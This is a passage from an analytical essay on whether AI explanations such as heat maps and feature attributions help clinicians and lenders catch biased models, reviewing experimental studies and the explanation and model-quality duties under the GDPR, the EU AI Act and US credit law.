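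According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of each clinician's cases used a deliberately biased model. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the problem.

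| Support | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost about 11 points of diagnostic accuracy when they used a biased model, and heat maps restored about 2 of them. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. The maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model. Switching from the standard model to a biased one lowered accuracy by 14.2 points without maps and 13.5 points with them, so the maps barely helped clinicians tell the two apart.

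Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the clinicians correctly judged not to have it.

The result doesn't rule out a small benefit from the maps. Unlike the survey participants, clinicians on a ward can examine the patient, but they also have less time. According to an editorial in the same journal, quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure will probably make deference to AI worse. The participants were people who make treatment decisions, but specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the maps better. Still, these maps did show the defect, and most hospitals could not count on getting clearer ones.

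### Following right and wrong advice

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them to spot errors. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in a share $q$ of cases. People follow its correct advice at a rate $a$ and its incorrect advice at a rate $b$. Their accuracy is then

$$qa+(1-q)(1-b)$$

If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often, $a$ and $b$ both rise. Accuracy improves when the AI is usually right and falls when it is usually wrong.

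*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that varied how much detail people saw about an AI's advice, which was correct 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time in the first condition and 77.4% in the fourth, which had a richer display. They also followed incorrect advice more often, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. These rates imply that people's accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time and people had followed its advice at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen from about 50% to 46%. The richer display would make no difference to accuracy if the AI were right in 47% of cases. A flawed model may be right much more often than that overall, but much less often for the patients or applicants its flaw affects.

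Explanations have hardly improved average accuracy either. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of AI without explanations, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one point. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

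Studies of clinicians give similarly mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

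Incorrect advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. There is therefore a lot of over-reliance for explanations to correct.

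In some settings, explanations don't stop people from following incorrect AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and lay people on decisions about teaching. Both groups made more errors when they saw an incorrect AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether it came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Highlighting made no notable difference to over-reliance. When shown only a label, tutors erred on 66.0% of the questions the AI got wrong, and lay people on 75.5%. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors' expertise may have protected them less against written reasoning than against a label.

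### When the explanation displays an unfair criterion

An explanation that lists gender as an input should be easier to act on than a heat map. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 350 people who predicted whether applicants would repay small loans. The researchers trained models to favour men. Some models used gender directly, and others used the applicant's university, where a women's college served as a proxy for gender. Each participant saw five men and five women, and the model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. The charts could show the actual contributions because the models were simple sums of weighted inputs.

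When the chart showed gender, participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. But they accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than participants without charts did. When the chart showed the university, they didn't notice the unfairness and accepted 7 points fewer women. Acceptance of men did not change significantly in either case.

The researchers then told participants that the model was biased. They also told some participants in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. The table shows the effects on parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. The models' own parity was 0.67.

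| Change | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias to people who have explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the link between colleges and gender to people who have explanations | – | +0.16 |
| Explanations and full disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

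The disclosures mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Participants who received both the explanations and the disclosures decided about as fairly as those who saw only the model's predictions. Explanations raised measured accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but this is weak evidence that they help, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often.

Participants' comments suggest that they relied on their own opinions of the universities when they had no charts, and that some adopted the model's opinion when they did. One who saw charts wrote of a woman's college that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after the AI was no longer available. In another, by Schoeffer and colleagues, people who saw protected traits highlighted overrode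 the AI more often, even when this made the outcome less fair.

Professionals did no better in a much larger experiment by the European Commission's research centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers asked 1,411 people who work in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. LIME graded each characteristic, so someone using the generic AI might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers also told these participants that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

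Participants given the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination, even with a visible trait and an explicit warning. Replacing the model helped more, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, though not bias by nationality. Because everyone with an AI also saw the grades, the experiment can't show whether the grades helped or hurt.

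Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were balanced across groups, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers. They measured each participant's absolute gap between groups in the share of candidates denied parole, and the average gap was smallest with the charts.

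However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. A gap based on a few decisions is larger by chance. If someone tosses a coin for each of $m$ candidates in each of two groups, the average gap is

$$\frac{\binom{2m}{m}}{4^m}$$

| Condition | Candidates per group | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
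| With AI | 8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI and bias chart | 16 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Coin tosses, which have no bias, produce almost the same decline. This suggests that chance could account for most or all of the improvement on this measure, although Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. The study is therefore weak evidence that displaying bias makes decisions fairer.

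### Why people follow a flawed model despite its explanation

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. With an added term for the reader's knowledge, a simple version of the idea is that a person checks the advice when

$$p\,d\,B>c$$

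Here $p$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $B$ is what the person gains by catching it, and $c$ is the effort that checking takes.

An explanation may lower $p$ because people take it as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, and that explanations make people follow both correct and incorrect predictions more often. Increased trust cannot fully explain the results of the lending experiment, though. Participants who saw that the model used gender rated it as working less well than participants without charts did, but they still accepted fewer women. They seem to have used the chart as information about the applicant even though they thought less of the model.

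Checking an explanation may also take too much effort. An AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal might list the ingredients as its explanation, but verifying the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories oneself. To isolate the effect of effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes. They did in harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for correct answers. A general impression that the AI is competent would not explain the effect of the larger payment.

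The effort of reading an explanation does not easily account for the results of Jabbour and colleagues, because their maps took only a glance to read. A more likely obstacle is that the clinicians did not know what a faulty model looks like, which makes $d$ small. According to AuntMinnie, 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The study did not train any group, so this is an inference, but two other experiments support it. Disclosing the link between colleges and gender helped participants who had explanations, and in the dog breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, only people who had received a warning and could test a specific concept clearly rejected the shortcut models.

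Telling the bankers and recruiters about the discrimination was not enough to make them avoid it. They were paid according to how well a chosen applicant performed or how much the applicant repaid, so they earned nothing extra for avoiding discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. For such overseers, $B$ may be close to zero even when the defect is obvious.

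### When explanations reduced over-reliance

The maze studies are the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance on their own. They required a task that was hard to do alone and an explanation that was easy to check. Mazes suit this because anyone can verify a route by tracing it to the exit.

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced reliance on incorrect predictions, but also on correct ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Staff at a hospital that adopted such a design would follow good advice less often, and some would probably complain.

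Explanations have sometimes helped people recover from an AI's mistake. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, some lay readers of radiology reports first answered wrongly and then received a wrong prediction from the AI. Seeing the explanation for that prediction led them to the correct answer. The review of medical studies also found that explanations of incorrect advice sometimes lowered clinicians' trust in the AI.

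Other positive results concern overall performance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that people inspecting electronic products identified defects more precisely with explanations and took no longer (4.50 seconds per image, compared with 4.61 without them). With a reasonably accurate AI, such gains could come from following correct advice more often, so they don't show that the same people would have caught a biased model.

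Training overseers is the least tested remedy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) makes this point in its title. Training is difficult partly because people learn to recognise errors by finding out which decisions were wrong, and a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. If the officer follows the model and refuses the applicant, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation that shows a route through a maze lets people check the model's answer, but an explanation of a loan refusal lets the officer check only that the applicant's debt is correct, not that the applicant would have defaulted.

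## What the law requires of explanations and of models

Some legal duties concern the explanation given to an applicant who is refused a loan, while others concern whether the scoring model is accurate, robust and free of unlawful bias. These duties often fall on different companies and seldom refer to each other, so an applicant can receive an explanation that meets the legal requirements even when the model breaks the law.

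### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that an organisation makes about a person solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises them (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). The person can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

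Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask for it later. Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and recitals help interpret a law but are not binding. Academics therefore argued for years about whether the right exists. State and colleagues think the right to contest implies it, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

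The GDPR does less to regulate the quality of the model. Recital 71 also calls for appropriate statistical procedures, few errors and no discriminatory effects, but like the rest of the recital, this is not binding. Article 5 contains a binding principle of accuracy, but it applies most clearly to the data a bank holds, such as an applicant's income, rather than to how well the model predicts default.

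Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which State and colleagues quote, addresses both concerns in one example, in which a lender refuses a loan because of a credit score. The lender must be able to explain the score and the rationale behind it. It also tells the applicant that it regularly tests the scoring method for fairness, effectiveness and bias, but it doesn't provide test results that the applicant could use to check this.

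Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the decision and the model only informs it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exception in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), which held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A doctor who looks at a model's output and then makes an independent diagnosis probably still falls outside the article.

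### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice settled much of the argument about the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the check worked, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic. The agency resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling considered the agency's answer sufficient. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 requires.

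The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

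The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A letter that cites debt when the decision was based on postcode would not meet this standard, however plausible. The judgment does not explain how to check faithfulness, and a customer cannot run the model. An authority or court that receives the protected information is in a better position to check.

A faithful explanation can meet the Court's standard even if the model is unfair. The postcode lender could tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan if she had lived in the other postcode. That explanation is true, short and easy to understand, but it does not reveal the gap in approval rates between the groups. The suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result also lets a lender choose among several true counterfactuals, as in the case of Alice and Bob.

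### The AI Act's duties on models

The AI Act places most of its requirements for high-risk systems on the provider. Article 10 requires suitable data for training, validation and testing. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article does not set a maximum gap between groups.

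To test for racial bias, a provider may need to know people's race, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. Article 4a, which the EU added through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, allows it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must protect the data and delete it after correcting the bias. Banks and other deployers may also use this exception, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

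Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act uses "robustness" for accidental problems and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks. For example, robustness covers a model that fails after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine, and cybersecurity covers one that an attacker can fool by altering a few pixels.

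The article therefore covers most of the fragility described earlier, but Nolte and colleagues find its terms vague. The Act does not define "robustness", "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and it leaves unclear how accuracy should count in measuring robustness. The article may also fail to exclude a model that relies on a shortcut, such as the patient's position, if the shortcut works at every hospital in the test, because the model will look both accurate and robust.

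Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the tests of accuracy and robustness, and any potentially discriminatory effects. Authorities and the bodies that certify products can see this documentation, but refused applicants cannot. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also see it under the amended Article 77, through the authority that supervises the market.

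### The AI Act's duties on explanations

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A bank may therefore receive test results and an explanation tool from a provider without any evidence that the tool is faithful.

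Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The Act requires this oversight to be effective but does not expressly require anyone to test whether an explanation helps overseers catch errors. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps barely helped clinicians catch a biased model's errors.

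Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a listed system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it can apply even if a loan officer signs the refusal.

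Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it usually excludes software that reads medical scans. A patient whose doctor relied on such software may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 or the GDPR, though national rules on informing patients may help.

Sovrano and colleagues translated these articles into properties that an explanation should have:

| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
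|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Stays stable under small input changes | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is brief | Required | Not required | Not required |
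| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |

This interpretation is reasonable, but the articles do not use these terms. The first column also contains a conflict. If a model draws on 20 inputs and each matters a little, a letter cannot be brief and include them all.

Sovrano and colleagues then scored ten explanation methods against each provision. For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, with 0.68. Anchors had the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory, but its top rating for brevity offset this in the average. SHAP received full marks for including all the inputs that mattered and no others, which is hard to reconcile with the examples in which it gives 0 to an input that determines the prediction. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one.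 They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

### Where the duties fail to meet

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires of the explanation | What it requires of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Organisation that decides | Intelligible and faithful | Nothing specific |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation that decides | Enough to contest the decision, on one reading | Human review on request |
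| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider | Nothing | Suitable data and checks for bias |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Description of the system's logic | Evidence of testing |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Output that deployers can interpret | Disclosure of test results to deployers |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly provider | Output that overseers can interpret correctly | Means to override it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider | Nothing | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and security |
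| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Clear and meaningful | Nothing |

Article 13 comes closest to joining the rules on explanations with the rules on models, since it requires the same instructions to include test results and help with interpretation. But those instructions go to the bank, and Article 86 does not require the bank to pass the results on to the applicant. Article 86 also does not mention Articles 10 or 15.

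This matters because, as Günther and colleagues showed, attributions and counterfactuals can be uninformative unless the reader has some guarantee about the model. The provider may have evidence for such a guarantee, but the applicant receives only the explanation.

Articles 10 and 15 do not require the provider to test its explanation method or to check whether the method would reveal a flaw that other tests had found. A provider could know from its tests that a model performed poorly for one group and still supply an explanation tool that never shows this.

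The Act does impose duties once somebody has found a flaw. Article 26 requires a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a system that breaks the rules. An explanation could trigger either duty, but only if its reader recognises the flaw.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

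Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June.

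The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. For regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection and may limit the AI Act's requirements there, so the duties for medical software could still change.

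Many existing systems will escape the new rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could keep using it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

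### Whether Article 86 already applies

Going by the Act's wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirm that the general date still applies to provisions without their own date, though neither discusses Article 86 by name.

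A bank could still object that Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk, is in a postponed section. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The stronger objection is that Article 111 exempts the "operators" of existing high-risk systems, a term that includes deployers, from the whole regulation except its ban on certain practices. Read literally, this means that someone refused by an existing scoring model has no right under Article 86 now and will gain none in December 2027 unless the model changes significantly. The regulation's recital 39 supports a narrower reading, because it explains the exemption mainly as a way to allow more units of an existing system to be sold without new certification. But it also refers to "any additional obligations", which a bank could cite in its favour.

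Until a court decides, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR. For many consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) also gives applicants a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Member states must apply their rules implementing the directive from 20 November 2026.

### Missing standards and draft guidelines

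The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the requirement that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission calls standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty".

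The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others were still in development that month, so providers had no harmonised standard for judging whether a model's accuracy was "appropriate" or its output interpretable enough.

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft in August, when the law firm DAC Beachcroft reviewed them in *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended* (2026). The consultation on the draft had closed in late July, and the firm expected a final version by the end of the year. Under the draft, involving a human does not change a system's classification, so a bank could not avoid the high-risk rules by having a loan officer approve each decision.

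The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence an individual decision. A language model that explains a credit score may therefore count as part of the high-risk system if a loan officer reads the explanation before deciding. If the model only writes the applicant's letter afterwards, it does not influence the decision and is probably not part of the system.

### Specific reasons under US credit law

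Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to requiring faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors that it actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to creditworthiness, so a lender that relied on the age of a car has to say so. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

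The commentary also accepts different baselines for choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the choice changes the main reason:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
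| Debt | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Credit history | 12 | 18 | 25 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on debt and 6 on credit history, so debt comes first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 6 points short on debt and 13 on credit history, so credit history comes first. Both answers are faithful and acceptable, but an applicant who wants to know what to improve would get different advice.

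The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in a May 2022 circular. It stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. No article of the AI Act expressly requires such a check.

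A second circular, in September 2023, warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it does not reflect the real one. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit because of particular spending behaviour, "purchasing history" is generally too vague. The language models that Agarwal and colleagues tested had a similar problem, because none of their nine reason codes covered the applicant's neighbourhood.

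The statute and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons, and the circulars interpret that duty. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance without changing the law, and it withdrew dozens of documents in a single notice in May 2025. Without the first circular, the duty would remain, but lenders would lack an explicit instruction to validate post hoc explanations.

Regulation B sets a standard for the model's quality only in a narrow case. A lender may score an applicant's age directly only if its scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", and it must validate the system and revalidate it over time. The Act also prohibits discrimination. Both rules are separate from the duty to give reasons, so an American refusal letter, like a European one, can give accurate reasons for a poor model's decision.

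### What legal experts thought of actual explanations

State and colleagues showed explanations of a credit decision to experts in law and AI. In their scenario, a bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to give each customer a risk score, and granted credit if the score was below 0.5. The experts answered a questionnaire as if they were the bank's internal legal consultant, although the explanations were meant for an ordinary customer. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

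They used SHAP, DiCE and LORE. LORE gives one rule that explains the decision and another that would have led to the opposite result. The experts therefore saw attributions and also the kind of counterfactuals that the Court of Justice considers potentially sufficient.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance with the GDPR were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied. The experts' judgements depended closely on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise their rights. This fits the Court's reasoning, which ties the explanation to the right to contest a decision. It also suggests that a table of SHAP values is unlikely to be enough on its own.

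The study also noted that a bank and its customer may want different things from an explanation. The bank may want to protect its model and avoid disputes, while the customer needs grounds for challenging the refusal. The legal questions that State and colleagues consider unresolved include how much transparency the law requires and how far intellectual property can limit it.

With so few participants, the study can identify concerns but not show how common they are. The researchers designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, so it does not cover Article 86. Their scenario also assumed that the bank had not manipulated the explanations, so the results show what lawyers want from an honest explanation but not whether they would recognise a false one.

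## How regulators should weigh an explanation

A supervisor who reviews a bank's scoring model may receive test results, technical documentation and letters to refused applicants. The law requires much of this material but doesn't specify how strongly a good explanation counts as evidence of a good model. Some researchers think supervisors should ignore companies' post hoc explanations. Others would accept them if the company chose a method that suits the legal duty and validated it.

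### When the company and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to help them. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest. For adversarial situations, the argument runs roughly as follows:

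1. The law requires explanations so that people can trust a system, contest its decisions or get a better result next time.
2. Only a true explanation reliably serves these aims.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations are defensible.
4. The company chooses among them, and its interests oppose the recipient's.
5. The recipient therefore can't rely on the explanation for any of these aims.

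Bordt and colleagues support the claim about ambiguity with experiments on standard datasets. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while an attribution based on DiCE's counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest. In a dataset of German loan applicants, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

A company can also change its explanations without changing the explanation method, by choosing a different type of model or a different baseline. On diabetes patient data, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the baseline from one group to everybody moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.

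In the most worrying result, the SHAP explanations for a breast tumour classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a version trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

Conflicting explanations do not necessarily mean that there is no true reason for a decision, because many of them answer different questions. Each question has a correct answer once someone specifies the baseline and other details, so a regulator who does this removes much of the company's choice of explanation. The company can still choose between equally accurate models that have different explanations, but each explanation may then be true of its own model.

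The parties' interests also overlap more than the argument implies. A bank loses money by refusing people who would repay, so it wants to find some of the same errors that applicants do. Their interests conflict most when an accurate explanation would reveal discrimination. Interests can also conflict in medicine, where a vendor that hopes to sell a model to a hospital has a reason to show it clean saliency maps.

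Supervision can change the incentives too. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who repeatedly explain their decisions to the same audience have a reason to be truthful, because the audience would eventually stop trusting them if their explanations were false. A refused applicant usually gets one letter, but a supervisor deals with the same bank every year and can penalize it for false explanations.

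Bordt and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on ambiguity. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run the model. If she can, she can also test its decisions directly on data she chooses, and she no longer needs the company's explanations.

This argument is convincing for a supervisor who wants to know whether a model is sound, except that explanations can suggest what to test. Saliency maps, for example, led DeGrave and colleagues to the position of patients' shoulders. The argument is less convincing for the applicant, who can't run the model and wouldn't learn from a test of approval rates why the bank refused her in particular.

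### Using models that people can read

Rudin would use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that no post hoc explanation is needed. She argues that when the data is a table of meaningful inputs, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a complex one. She considers a rule that would bar companies from using a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

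Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* makes a legal version of this argument, which is that a right to an explanation of automated decisions is feasible only if the models are interpretable. It predicts some loss of accuracy but argues that there are other reasons to limit automated decisions.

The models that Bordt and colleagues trained give a rough idea of how much accuracy a simpler model loses. On the German loan data, a complex model was 76% accurate and logistic regression 74%. On the diabetes data, a random forest was 74% accurate and linear regression 71%. These gaps could be due to chance, because the datasets are small and the researchers weren't trying to maximize each type of model's accuracy. If a gap of 2 points were real, though, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 2,000 more errors by using the simpler model.

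An interpretable model solves the problem of false explanations, but it can still be flawed. The postcode lender's rule is easy to read, and the fragile model with 1,000 weights was linear. One of Rudin's own examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Its first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20. Anyone can see that the model uses sex, which is an advantage, but someone still has to decide whether to allow that.

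Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial situations. A company would still choose which interpretable model to use. For medical scans, no short formula exists that a doctor could read, because single pixels mean nothing on their own.

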